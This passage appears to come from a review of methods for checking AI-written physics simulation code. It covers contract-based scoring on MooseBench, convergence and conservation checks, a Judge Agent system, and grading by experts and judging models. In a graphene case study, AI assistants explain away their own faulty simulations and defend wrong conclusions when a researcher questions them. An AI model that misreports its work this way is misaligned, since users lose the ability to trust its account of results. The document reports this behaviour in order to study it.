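Which model writes the contract also seems to matter little. When GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were given each other's contracts, the mean score of either model's final code changed by less than 0.01. This suggests that most of the difficulty is in writing the code, at least when descriptions are as complete as MooseBench's. Engineers often describe their problems less fully, and a model then has to guess what they meant.

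### Comparing two contracts

Two correct files may use different names for the same quantity, such as "T" and "temp", so the program ignores names and gives each variable a signature, the sorted set of operator types that act on it. In the tube, v has diffusion, a time derivative and a reaction, while u has diffusion, a time derivative and a source. The program pairs variables that have the same signature. If two variables share one, as two chemicals with the same kind of equation would, it compares their boundary conditions and then their coefficients. The published procedure does not cover the case where a missing term leaves a variable with a signature that matches nothing. The program must handle this case somehow, because it correctly reported the missing link in the tube.

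Once the variables are paired, the program looks for each requested term in the generated file. A term matches if it has the same variable and operator type. Coefficients match if they differ by at most 10% of the requested value:

|α_requested − α_generated| / |α_requested| ≤ 0.1

For the rod, this rule accepts any conductivity from 2.7 to 3.3, which puts the right end's final temperature between 66.0 and 69.8 degrees. The rule is not symmetric. A conductivity of 2.7 passes if the user asks for 3, but 3 is 11% off and fails if she asks for 2.7. Song and colleagues chose this deliberately, since the requested value is the specification.

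Each comparison is a checkpoint with a weight that reflects how serious the fault would be:

| Weight | Fault |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | Missing or wrong time derivative or inertia term |
| 3.0 | Wrong main operator |
| 2.0 | Missing link between variables, or wrong type of boundary or initial condition |
| 1.0 | Right operator with a wrong value |
| 0.7 | Missing source |
| 0.5 | Details that do not affect the physics |

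The Intent Fidelity Score is the share of the total weight that the file keeps:

IFS = 1 − (sum of the weights of failed checkpoints) / (sum of all weights)

A missing time derivative gets the largest weight because it turns an equation that describes a process into one that describes only its end state. Song and colleagues call the weights engineering choices, and at least one is open to dispute. They give a missing source less weight than a wrong value, on the grounds that it mainly changes quantities rather than structure. But in the earlier example, omitting the heat source removed the entire effect that the user wanted to study. The direction of the paper's main comparison does not seem to depend on the weights, since correcting the code still raised the average score, though by less, when all structural faults counted equally.

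### Scoring the rod

In a simplified version of the calculation, the rod has six checkpoints worth 14 points in total: 4 for the time derivative, 3 for diffusion, 2 for each end, 2 for the initial condition and 1 for the conductivity. The weights follow the table above, but the list is an illustration, not output from Song and colleagues' software.

| Fault | Points lost | Score | Right end, final state |
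|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 68 °C |
| No time derivative | 4 | 0.71 | 68 °C |
| Right end fixed at 20 °C | 2 | 0.86 | 20 °C |
| No condition at the right end | 2 | 0.86 | 100 °C |
| Conductivity 0.3 instead of 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 30.4 °C |

The lowest-scoring fault leaves the final temperature exactly right, while the highest-scoring one makes it nearly 38 degrees too low. The scores are calculated correctly, but they measure how far the file departs from the request, and Song and colleagues state that they do not certify the physical result. Someone who needs to know how long the rod takes to warm up would probably agree with the ranking, but it would be wrong for finding only the final temperature.

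The real list of checkpoints also covers the location and value of each boundary condition, the initial value and the time scheme. Every added checkpoint raises the total, so the same fault lowers the score less in a complicated simulation than in a simple one, even if it does as much damage to the answer. If the rod's total were 20 points, a program whose only fault was a wrong conductivity would score 0.95.

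The contract includes the domain, but Song and colleagues do not list it among the things they score. If they don't score it, a program that made the rod 2 m long would lose no points, although the rod's right end would settle at 54.3 degrees instead of 68. The method would also miss a mistake like the one in the previous section, where an agent got the geometry of two obstacles in a flow wrong.

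### What the theorems guarantee

Song and colleagues prove three theorems about the procedure. The first states that, given a valid input file and a correct mapping table, the reconstruction yields exactly one term for every kernel the table covers, of the type the table assigns to it. The second states that a file with a score of 1 agrees with the requested contract at every checkpoint. The third states that a file that departs from the contract at any checkpoint scores below 1.

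The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the definitions. The results therefore depend mostly on their conditions, especially on the table, which covers 762 of the 766 kernel terms (99.5%) in MooseBench's reference files. The score leaves out kernels that the table does not cover. This hardly matters for the benchmark, but a laboratory that writes its own kernels would have to add each one to the table before relying on the score.

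Even a correct table can be too coarse. DarcyFluxPressure, the kernel from the leading example, shares the type "other" with nine more kernels, including NullKernel, which contributes nothing. Under the published matching rule, a file that applied NullKernel to the pressure would count as having a term of the right type for the right variable.

A similar problem arises in phase-field simulations, which follow how regions in a material, such as crystal grains, grow and shrink. The standard equation has one term for what happens inside a region and another for the boundary between regions. MOOSE has a kernel for each, AllenCahn and ACInterface, but the table gives both the same type. The matching rule requires only that the file contain some term with the right variable and type. Read literally, it would accept AllenCahn as a match for a missing ACInterface. Without the boundary term, each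 point of the material would evolve independently of the others. The software may well count the two separately, since the proof of the second theorem assumes that terms match one to one.

The score formula adds up checkpoints from the requested contract, so it would not cover an extra term such as an unrequested heat source. But the second theorem assumes that extra terms count as failures, and the model's instructions for correcting a file include removing them. Presumably the software penalises extra terms in a way that the formula does not show.

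The theorems also allow false alarms in the everyday sense. Suppose a model divides the heat equation by ρc, as many textbooks do. The conduction coefficient becomes 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3, and the other coefficients scale by the same factor. The temperatures are identical, but the published rule compares coefficients one at a time, so it would reject the file. A comparison of answers would accept it. Comparing equations requires a standard way of writing them, and the mapping table standardises kernel names more thoroughly than algebra.

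### Building MooseBench

To test the method, Song and colleagues needed tasks that left no doubt about which equation was requested. They wrote 260 task descriptions and kept 220. The descriptions use the language of engineers and physicists and avoid the names of MOOSE objects, so a model cannot copy those names from the prompt. Each description is meant to be complete, with the geometry, conditions, material values and time setting.

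Taking the requested equation from an expert's input file risks being circular. If the mapping table had a wrong entry for a kernel, the same error would appear in the contracts for the expert's file and the model's, and the two would agree. An audit therefore examined the description, the expert's file and the contract side by side, checking among other things whether the description implied what the file contained and whether the table covered every operator. Every reference contract also scored 1 when compared with itself, but this tests the software and is little evidence that the contracts are right.

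The tasks fall into seven families. The table gives the mean IFS when a model wrote the file directly from the description. Files that could not be parsed count as zero.

| Family | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction, time-dependent | 66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Heat conduction, steady | 36 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Heat and flow in porous material | 30 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
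| Elastic deformation | 28 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Heat, flow and deformation in porous material | 20 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Permanent deformation | 20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Phase-field | 20 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Nearly half the tasks concern heat conduction because, Song and colleagues explain, that field supplied many stable examples with clear equations. The models do comparatively well on these tasks, so an overall average is a poor guide for someone who works on, say, the deformation of wet soil.

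The tasks also differ in size. The simplest, such as a membrane with a fixed concentration on each side, have at most four checkpoints. The hardest is a chain of reactions in a tube, in which substance A turns into B and B into C. Its equations have three variables and ten terms. Six terms describe how the three substances diffuse and change over time, and the other four describe A's decay, B's formation and decay, and C's formation. The task also has six boundary conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.73 on it.

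Across all tasks, boundary conditions were wrong most often. They were at least partly wrong in 56% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's files, 60% of GPT-5.4's and 66% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Missing or extra terms affected 25% to 40% of the files, and initial conditions were wrong in only about 1%.

Some of the boundary errors may be harmless. In the reaction tube, the description sets a value for A on the left and for C on the right and requires zero flux everywhere else. The reference has six conditions, one for each substance at each end, so four must be zero-flux conditions. A model that relied on the finite-element method's default of zero flux would solve the requested equation but lack those four conditions. Song and colleagues don't say whether their program fills in the default. If it doesn't, the figures for boundary errors are somewhat too high.

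### A separate score for coefficients

The IFS gives coefficients little weight and misses some of them altogether. In MOOSE, a kernel often refers to a material property by name, and that property may depend on others in a chain that the reconstruction does not follow. Song and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the Material Consistency Score:

MCS = (facts in the reference that the generated file reproduces) / (facts in the reference)

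A fact is an explicit number or label, such as a conductivity, a heat-transfer coefficient or the type of material model. Numbers may differ by up to 10%, as before, but labels must match exactly, and all facts count equally. Suppose the reference for the rod contains the three facts k, ρc and h. A file with a conductivity of 0.3 then has an MCS of 0.67, compared with an IFS of 0.93 in the illustrative calculation. The score is undefined if the reference contains no such facts. The comparison was possible for 176 of the 220 generated files in one set.

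A file can contain the right number without using it in the equation. Song and colleagues describe a file that GPT-4.1-mini wrote for the substance in the square, this time with a contract as a checklist. It included the flux and the time derivative that the same model had left out when working directly from the problem description, and it scored 0.80, up from 0.53. By their account, the file had a material block with the requested diffusivity of 0.1 and a kernel called Diffusion. But the mapping table lists Diffusion as a kernel with no coefficient, which amounts to a diffusivity of 1. If the file did use that kernel, the 0.1 would have had no effect, and after 2 seconds the concentration at the right edge would have been about 1 mol/m³ instead of about 5.

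The program marked the coefficient as wrong. Song and colleagues attribute this to the program reading the diffusivity as text instead of a number, which would make it a false alarm. But if the kernel was plain Diffusion, the coefficient really was wrong, though the program may have marked it for the wrong reason.

### Other simulation languages

The method suits any language in which each piece of code stands for a known piece of the equation. UFL, the language of the finite-element package FEniCS, is perhaps an even better fit than MOOSE because its users write out the weak form themselves. Simula's *Introduction to FEniCS*, a teaching page from a Norwegian research laboratory, solves Darcy's equation with the line

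F = kappa_over_mu * dot(grad(p), grad(v)) * dx - S * v * dx

Here v is the test function, S is a source and dx marks an integral over the whole domain. The first term matches the Darcy integral above almost symbol for symbol. Devito, a package that computes on regular grids, uses the original equation instead of the weak form, but the equation is still visible in the code. The notebook *Darcy flow equation* builds it from symbolic objects for the divergence and the gradient.

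Song and colleagues wrote parsers for UFL, Devito and two more languages, FreeFEM and FiPy. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. For the results in the last column of the table, the model also received a list of differences between its code and its contract and could correct them.

| Language and tasks | Number | Mean IFS, written directly | Mean IFS, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFL, five physics families | 25 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
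| UFL, hard tasks | 30 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| UFL, from documentation | 12 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| FreeFEM, from documentation | 11 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| FiPy, from documentation | 7 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Devito, from documentation | 9 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

These trials show that the comparison can be set up outside MOOSE, but not much more. Three of the four languages have only 27 tasks between them, and the model had scored below 0.7 on only eight of those. Nobody ran the programs, so it is unknown how many work. Song and colleagues expect the method to carry over to the Firedrake library, which also uses UFL, but they have not tried it.

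OpenFOAM fits less well, which is a considerable limitation because much of the work on generated simulations uses it. Its source code has an operator for each term. For example, OpenFOAM's *Euler implicit time scheme* explains that fvm::ddt(phi) adds the time derivative of phi to the system of equations. But these operators belong to the finite-volume method, which balances the flow into and out of each cell and has no weak form to recover. They also usually sit inside ready-made solvers. The files that a user or a model writes select a solver and supply its settings, but omit much of the equation, which is built into the solver. Song and colleagues conclude that OpenFOAM would need a different kind of target for the comparison.

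Recovering the equation from a deal.II program is difficult because the library lets users write the same term in very different ways. They typically write C++ loops that visit each cell and add numbers to a matrix, so a checker would have to work out what the loops compute. That requires general program analysis, which is a much harder problem, and Song and colleagues chose MOOSE largely to avoid it.

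## The case for checking results against mathematics and physical laws

An engineer who simulates a new machine part has no reference solution and may not be able to read an input file, but she still knows some facts about the answer. On this view, she should test the program against those facts. In the rod example, heat cannot vanish, so whatever enters must either leave or warm the rod. No point can be colder than 20 degrees or hotter than 100, because nothing inside the rod generates or absorbs heat. As she refines the grid, the computed temperatures should approach fixed values at a rate that mathematicians can work out in advance.

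Engineers checked programs this way long before language models. In *Code verification*, a chapter of his textbook with William Oberkampf, Roy (2013) explains why ordinary software tests are not enough. A simulation's output depends on the grid, the time step, the solver's tolerance and the number of digits used in the arithmetic, so nobody can know in advance what output a correct program should give.

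### Heat in and heat out

The simplest check is to compare the heat entering the rod with the heat leaving it. In the rod's final state, 96 watts per square metre enter on the left and the same amount leaves on the right. After one week, 111 watts per square metre are entering and only 91 are leaving, so the rod is still warming up. The right end is at 65.5 degrees by then, which an engineer might mistake for its final temperature.

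While a process is still under way, the balance has to include what the system stores. Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CFD Forge*, simulated a gas flowing over a step in a channel at twice the speed of sound. At the end of the run, 16% less mass was leaving the channel than entering it. A check that compared only inflow and outflow would have rejected a correct simulation, because the missing mass was building up behind a shock front moving upstream. With the stored mass included, the balance closed to within one part in ten billion.

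A balance can close even when the result is wrong. In the program that covers the rod's first week in a single implicit Euler step, 238.6 watts enter the rod, 66.7 leave and 171.9 warm it. These figures balance exactly, yet the right end is 12 degrees too cold. The method computes each step from such a balance, so the balance closes however long the step is. Oza and colleagues likewise say that their own check confirms that the simulation accounts for all the mass, but not that it is accurate.

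### How fast the error should shrink

To test accuracy, engineers measure how quickly the error falls as the grid gets finer. With a method of order p, the error is roughly proportional to the grid spacing raised to the power p. Halving the spacing therefore cuts the error of a second-order method to about a quarter, and that of a first-order method to about half. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, gives the formula for the order that a program actually achieves:

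p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r

Here E is the error on each grid and r is the ratio of the two spacings. Roy ranks this test as more rigorous than an expert's judgment, a single comparison with an exact answer, or a check only that the error shrinks.

The test needs an exact answer, which a manufactured solution provides. Engineers developed manufactured solutions to test software, and PDEAgent-Bench uses them to set tasks for models. The chosen solution need not be physically realistic. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, requires only that it exercise every term of the equation.

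A rod has conductivity 3, its left end is held at zero degrees, and its right end is insulated. If we choose the temperature T = 100 sin(πx/2), the slope is zero at the right end, as insulation requires, and the source must be 75π² sin(πx/2) to satisfy the steady heat equation. The table gives the error at the right end, where the exact temperature is 100 degrees, for three versions of a simple finite-difference program.

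| Cells | Correct program | Crude treatment of the insulated end | Conductivity 0.3 instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.30 | 29.5 | 913 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 15.1 | 903 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 7.6 | 901 |

Each time the grid spacing is halved, the correct program's error falls by a factor of four, so its order is 2. The crude version sets the last temperature equal to its neighbour's, and its error only halves, even though it uses the second-order formula everywhere else. With the wrong conductivity, the error levels off at 900 degrees however fine the grid is.

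The test can detect very small mistakes. In his 1998 paper, Roache describes a commercial groundwater program in which a first-order error in a single corner cell reduced the whole solution to first-order accuracy. He also recalls that the method was first used on machine-written code, about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran generated by a symbolic-algebra system in the 1980s. Nobody could have checked the code by reading it, but the convergence test verified it. He concludes that reading source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for verification, so he disagrees with those who would compare equations.

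The method has limits even for its intended purpose. Roy notes that the software must accept arbitrary source terms, and that solutions with shock waves were still an open research problem in 2004. Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, report that the method can find any mistake that affects the order of accuracy, but their blind tests also include mistakes it cannot expose, such as those that only make the solver slower.

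A new problem has no exact answer to compare against, so the engineer has to estimate the error from results on two grids. If the method is second-order and the finer grid has half the spacing, the error on the finer grid is about a third of the difference between the two results. The correct program gives 100.32 degrees with 8 cells and 100.08 with 16. The difference is 0.24, so the estimated error is 0.08, which matches the actual error. When only two grids are available, Roache recommends reporting three times this estimate as a safety margin.

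### An accurate solution of the wrong equation

The main weakness of this approach is that the same estimate measures error against the equation in the program, even when the user asked for a different one. With a conductivity of 0.3, the program gives 1,003.2 degrees on the coarser grid and 1,000.8 on the finer one, so the estimated error is 0.8 degrees. That is correct for the program's equation, whose exact answer is 1,000 degrees, but the true error for the user's equation is about 901 degrees.

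The order-of-accuracy test revealed this mistake only because the manufactured source came from the requested equation. A tester who derived the source from the program's own equation would have used 0.3 and seen second-order convergence.

Wrong boundary conditions are even harder to find. Roache shows that one manufactured solution can satisfy fixed-value, fixed-flux and Robin conditions if the numbers in each are chosen to fit. The test can therefore show that the software handles all three types correctly, but not that the user's file selects the right one. His 1998 paper lists five places where errors can enter: the code, its instructions, the problem setup, the definition of a test case and the interpretation of the results. Verifying the code removes errors from the code and, if done thoroughly, from the instructions. When a language model writes an input file for well-tested software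 such as MOOSE, it makes its mistakes in the problem setup.

Three rod programs confirm this. One has a fixed right end, one has a wrong conductivity, and one has no condition at the right end. In the final state of each, as much heat leaves the rod as enters it, and every temperature lies between 20 and 100 degrees. All three also converge at the expected rate.

A physical check can catch these programs if it uses information from the request. The description implies that the heat loss at the right end is 2 × (T − 20). In the program that fixes the end at 20 degrees, this formula gives zero, but 240 watts are leaving. The engineer could also try the limiting case of a zero heat-transfer coefficient, where the whole rod should warm to 100 degrees, but this program has no such coefficient to change. These checks are close to comparing equations, and they need someone who has read the request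 correctly.

### Automating the checks

Some wrong setups produce results that break a physical law. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from computed tomography, which reconstructs a cross-section of an object from X-ray measurements at many angles. One generated program assumed that the measurements covered 360 degrees when they covered 180. The resulting image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, although a material cannot absorb a negative amount of X-rays.

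Yang's system, published in March 2026, automates checks like this one. One agent turns a description into a structured specification, a Judge Agent examines it, and another agent writes and runs the solver. Yang sets four conditions for a problem that such a system can solve reliably:

- It has a finite description, including the quantity wanted and the tolerance.
- It has exactly one solution, which changes only gradually as the input data change.
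- Some numerical method converges to that solution at a known rate.
- A program can compute an upper limit on the error, and this limit is within the tolerance.

The last condition is stricter than it may seem, because a program can produce a good approximation without being able to prove it is good.

Before the run, the Judge makes five checks. It tests whether the units agree, whether the boundary and initial conditions are compatible, and whether the problem has a unique solution that the chosen method can reach stably. It also classifies the problem and estimates how much computation it will need. If a check fails, the system redesigns its approach up to three times or rejects the problem. After the run, an audit examines conservation laws, symmetries, physical limits and residuals.

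Yang tested the system on 134 cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model. Twelve were development problems, 72 came from 12 outside scientists, and 50 were inputs designed to defeat the system. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) gave a wrong answer with no warning. The checks before the run reduced this to 8 (6%), and the audit reduced it to 2 (1.5%). On the 72 outside tasks, the success rate was 89% with the Judge and 53% without it.

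The 89% success rate leaves eight tasks unsolved, but the 1.5% counts only wrong answers that arrive without a warning. The Judge rejected five of the eight tasks, three because they had no well-defined solution and two because their descriptions were ambiguous. A rejection takes up the user's time but does not mislead her. Two more tasks ran out of memory. Only one produced a wrong answer, and Yang lists it as having failed the audit, so it may have come with a warning. Six of the 64 successes also carried a warning that somebody had to look into.

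Both remaining silent failures occurred where a small change in conditions switches a system from one kind of behaviour to another. For example, a column buckles sideways under a heavy enough load, but a perfectly straight column still satisfies the equations, so a simulation that misses the buckling breaks no physical law. Yang proposes re-solving such problems with the parameters changed by 5% and flagging any large jump in the solution, but has not tested this.

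One reason for caution is that Yang founded the company that develops the system, although an outside coordinator collected the 72 tasks before any of them ran, and the scientists who submitted them evaluated the results. The perfect score on the 12 development problems is weak evidence because those problems shaped the checks. Neither 42% nor 1.5% is the rate an ordinary user should expect, because 50 of the 134 cases were meant to cause trouble.

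The biggest concern is that the error limit holds only if the specification is right, and a language model writes it. Given 20 ambiguous or incomplete requests, the model wrote wrong equations for four. The Judge caught all four because they had inconsistent units or physically impossible parameters. A specification that wrongly fixes the right end of a rod at 20 degrees has consistent units, ordinary parameters and exactly one solution, so it would probably pass the published checks.

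### Growing graphene in six stages

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes what happens when a person applies physical checks one stage at a time. In April and May 2026, a researcher used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom layer of carbon. The researcher had a background in electrical engineering but no training in fluid mechanics, and had never used the simulation framework MOOSE. In the growth process, a thin gas containing methane and hydrogen flows through a hot tube over a copper foil. Carbon from the methane settles on the foil, and the hydrogen etches some of it away.

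When the researcher requested the whole simulation in one prompt, neither GPT nor Claude Opus 4.6 ever wrote a file that converged. They then built it in six stages, setting a criterion for each stage beforehand.

| Stage | Physics | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | No loss of methane without a reaction |
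| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up as its density falls |
| 5 | Methane in expanding gas | Mass balances within 1%; no loss of methane without a reaction |
| 6 | Growth and etching | Foil coverage between 0 and 1; methane balances within 0.3%; stage 5 result returns without the reaction |

One error looked like a chemical reaction consuming methane. As the gas heats from 300 to 1,273 K, it expands about fourfold and speeds up by the same factor. The methane passing each point per second is ρuY, where ρ is the gas's density, u its speed and Y the methane's share of the mass. If there is no reaction, both ρuY and ρu stay constant along the tube, so Y should too. Without guidance from the literature, both assistants chose a MOOSE kernel that leaves out ρ and treats uY as the conserved quantity. A fourfold rise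 in speed would then reduce Y to a quarter of its initial value in the absence of diffusion.

In the simulation itself, where methane diffuses quickly, Y fell by less than 1%, but the drop looked plausible because it occurred right around the foil, where a real reaction would consume methane. In another version, where diffusion dominated, Y dropped to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the tube, which also looked plausible. Switching off the reaction exposes the error, because any remaining difference between the two ends must then be numerical. With the correct form of the equation, this difference fell below 0.01%.

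Another set of errors survived because Claude kept explaining them away, even though the researcher had already supplied rules from the literature. Graphene can only grow on bare copper, so the deposition rate should include a factor that depends on 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction of the foil that is covered. Claude's first version of stage 6 left out this self-limiting factor and the etching. The next revision had a reaction boundary with no effect, a fixed methane concentration and inconsistent units. The one after that had an inverted density formula, and the foil was 98.5% covered after half a second. Chiang and He say this was about 200 times too fast, but the rates they publish for the corrected model imply an even larger discrepancy.

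Claude attributed the results of all three versions to a low Damköhler number (the ratio of reaction speed to transport speed). A low value can explain why the gas loses hardly any methane, but not why the foil fills up in half a second. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended the same conclusion with more elaborate arguments.

The version with the inverted formula passed several physical checks. It converged, its coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and its mass balance was almost perfect. The fault shows up in a hand estimate of how long growth should take, the number of sites on the foil divided by the deposition rate. The researcher had to audit the equations term by term to find the causes. GPT had a similar problem. A faulty density formula reduced deposition almost to zero, and GPT also blamed a low Damköhler number. A mass balance cannot detect this fault, because a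 simulation in which nothing reacts conserves methane perfectly.

The longest-lived error was the inlet speed, which GPT set to 14.6 m/s in stage 3 when it should have been 3.45 m/s. The criterion for that stage was that the speed at the centre should be twice the speed at the inlet. This ratio doesn't depend on the inlet speed, so the check could not catch the error. By Chiang and He's count, the error lasted 13 prompts, until the researcher found it in stage 6. A short calculation from the gas supply, pressure, temperature and tube width gives 3.45 m/s. Using the furnace's temperature instead of the inlet's gives 14.6 m/s, which may be how the mistake arose. The criterion is also open to question, because the factor of two holds for a round tube, while the final two-dimensional model represents flow between flat walls, where the factor would be 1.5.

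The rules from the literature, such as an instruction to use ρuY, reduced the prompts needed for stage 6 from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. These counts come from one person working on one reactor, and GPT changed from version 5.4 to 5.5 while that person was working without the rules, so they are weak evidence about the models in general. The errors are better evidence, because a reader can follow the physics and see why each check passed or failed.

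### Leaving the verdict to fixed rules

Claude defended its own mistakes, which suggests that a model should not decide whether its own simulation is acceptable. In CFD Forge, Oza and colleagues' system for OpenFOAM simulations, ordinary code makes that decision. For each type of flow, the code applies an acceptance contract, which is a list of numerical checks on the result. (Song and colleagues' physics contract instead lists what the input file should contain.) A small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, interprets the request, diagnoses problems and proposes corrections, but it cannot accept a result.

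A simulation of gas in a nozzle shows why a contract should include more than a comparison with a known answer. After one millisecond, the values at the exit were within 0.7% of theory. But the flows at different points along the nozzle differed by 1.35%, and the contract allowed only 0.1%, so the system continued the run to six milliseconds before accepting it. In a fully settled run of the same nozzle, the exit pressure was 1.8% away from theory, so the unfinished run had matched theory more closely.

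A simulation of turbulent flow around a cube had a subtler fault. The average drag had settled to within 0.1%, but the average size of the sideways force more than doubled between the first and second halves of the final period. A contract that checked only the drag would have accepted the run. The rule that rejects it was written after the data had been seen, so the case illustrates the need for such a rule but does not test it.

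They also altered the records of an accepted simulation in 18 ways, such as marking the solver as unfinished. When Gemini judged the evidence alone, 13 of these changes were visible to it, and it accepted 12 of the 13 in all three attempts. When it also received the results of the checks, it accepted none. The two setups also differed in their prompts, and a fixed rule with no language model gave the same verdicts as the full system. The experiment used one small model and edited records instead of faulty simulations, so it doesn't show how often a contract would catch a wrong setup.

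Contracts can contain mistakes too. One check treated a routine start-up message as a fatal error and rejected a healthy run. An expert also has to write each contract, and CFD Forge's agent has only two, one for nozzles and one for channels with a step. Reference solutions require expert work as well, but a contract covers a range of shapes and operating conditions rather than a single case.

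## The case for grading by experts and judging models

Some requests have no single right answer. If an astronomer asks whether a planet placed between two others would have a stable orbit, the answer depends on where the planet is, so a good program has to try many positions. Ali-Dib and Menou (2023), in *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs*, gave GPT-4 problems of this kind, and it always put the planet halfway between its neighbours' orbits. A tester has no reference solution for such a request, and a comparison of contracts would need requirements that the request doesn't state. An expert who reads the program can still see that it tries only one position.

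*SimBench* gives a second reason to have a competent reader grade the program. A single small mistake can make a long program fail its test, and the failure doesn't show how good the rest of the program is or what to fix.

### Marking a program line by line

Ali-Dib and Menou wrote 47 problems that could appear in a take-home exam for doctoral students, on planetary orbits, stars, one-dimensional fluids and chaotic systems. GPT-4, in its version from March 2023, wrote one solution to each. The authors then read the solutions and marked four kinds of faulty line:

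- Coding error: for instance, the line calls a function that does not exist.
- Physics error: the line contradicts the physics of the problem.
- Unnecessary: for instance, the line defines a parameter that the program never uses.
- Insufficient: for instance, the line sets the tolerance for a "steady state" without any physical reason for the value.

One problem described a quantity carried along by a flow and asked for outflow conditions at both ends, meaning that the solution's slope is zero there. GPT-4 instead fixed the value at 1 at each end, the same kind of mistake as fixing the right end of the rod at 20 degrees. The graders marked both lines of code as physics errors.

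About 70–90% of the lines were free of faults, but none of the programs was fully satisfactory. A 40-line program with 90% sound lines still has four faulty ones, and one can be enough to change the problem. Each solution also received an overall grade, and about 40% could plausibly have passed the exam.

These figures are out of date, since current models are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, but the difficulties of grading have changed less. Each author graded the solutions to the problems they had written. As a check, each also graded four solutions from the other's set, and they agreed on more than 90% of the errors. This check covered only eight programs, and the authors describe their error counts as lower limits because they probably missed some. They also did not run the programs systematically. Grading took about 10 hours, while GPT-4 had written all 47 solutions in about 15 minutes.

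### A marking scheme for a judging model

SimBench hands the grading to a language model. It covers 34 systems in the physics simulator Chrono, with three successive requests for each. For a Mars rover, the first asks for a simulation of the rover driving over hard ground, the second adds an obstacle and changes the starting position, and the third attaches a laser scanner. The judging model receives the program, usually an expert's script for the same request, and in some tests an excerpt from the software's documentation. It starts from 100 points and makes deductions:

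| Criterion | Points | Typical deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 40 | 15 for a missing essential component, 10 for one set up wrongly |
| Correctness | 30 | 15 for a misuse of the software that could greatly change the simulation, 10 for a logical error |
| Code quality | 10 | 5 to 10 for code that is hard to read |
| Efficiency | 10 | 5 for each redundant calculation |
| Error handling | 5 | 5 if there is none |
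| Visualisation | 5 | 3 to 5 for a poor setup |

The itemised deductions show a programmer what to fix, which a failed test often doesn't. But the last four criteria, worth 30 points, have little to do with whether the program simulates the right thing. A rod program that holds the right-hand end at 20 degrees might lose 10 points for a wrongly configured component and 15 for the changed behaviour, and so score 75. A correct program that is untidy and slow and has no error handling or plot could score 70.

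The researchers took five expert scripts and made five faulty variants of each, with mistakes that often come up in Chrono's user forum. They then revised the judging model's instructions, without training it for the job, until it ranked a small group of models in the same order as the experts did.

Comparing programs with an expert's script can penalize reasonable alternatives, a problem that grading was supposed to avoid. The first request for each system is usually vague on purpose, so the model has to choose many values itself, yet the judge deducts points for departures from the script. Programs for the first request averaged about 20 points, and those for the second averaged about 29 points more. SimBench attributes the rise to the existing code that models receive with the second request. Programs for the first request may also have lost points for reasonable choices that differed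 from the expert's.

### Grading the physics of simulations that run

Judges can also apply a pass mark to the physics alone. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatCFD*, describe a system in which two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, write and repair OpenFOAM simulations. They tested it on 205 tutorial cases and 110 variants with changed settings. It produced a simulation that ran in 82.1% of cases, but only 68.12% of all cases had what they call physical fidelity. To qualify, a simulation must meet three criteria:

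- Its initial and boundary conditions match the user's description.
- Its physical properties, models and parameters are appropriate and consistent.
- Pictures of the resulting flow show the same features as the known correct flow.

A simulation counts as wrong if it fails any of these. By these figures, about one in six of the simulations that ran had the wrong physics. Fan and colleagues attributed 60% of the problems to wrong boundary conditions, initial conditions and starting distributions of fluids.

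*IteraSim RAG* (Kumar, 2026) describes ChatCFD's Physics Interpreter as evaluating whether a running case is physically meaningful. In ChatCFD's own paper, that component only summarizes the finished simulation for the user. Its score of 97.4% measures the quality of those summaries, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The system could describe the physics well even though it often failed to put it into the simulation files, so a convincing summary does not show that the simulation is correct.

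The paper doesn't say whether people or a model applied the three fidelity criteria, or how often two graders would agree. Some evidence suggests that the grading was lenient. Among the simulations that ran, those by the rival system Foam-Agent met the criteria more often than ChatCFD's, and so more than 83% of the time. In Somasekharan and colleagues' comparison with reference solutions, Foam-Agent's figure was only about 40%. However, the tasks differed, and Foam-Agent successfully ran only 42.3% of ChatCFD's cases. Fan and colleagues point out that a system that can run only simple cases will look better on this measure.

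Two harder cases came from research papers, with ten attempts at each. For the flow around an aircraft wing, eight attempts ran for at least ten steps, but only four matched the paper's solver, turbulence model and boundary conditions exactly. For a nozzle, six ran and three matched exactly. The researchers also tested the system with a simplified step for extracting the setup from the paper. Eight wing simulations still ran, but none matched exactly. The model tended to use generic inlet and outlet conditions instead of the special open-air conditions the wing needed.

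The 68% figure is also specific to tutorial-like cases. In *PhyNiKCE*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) used ChatCFD's design as a baseline on practical cases without a matching tutorial, this time with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The baseline's accuracy was 26%, compared with 51% for their own system.

### Auditing a whole experiment

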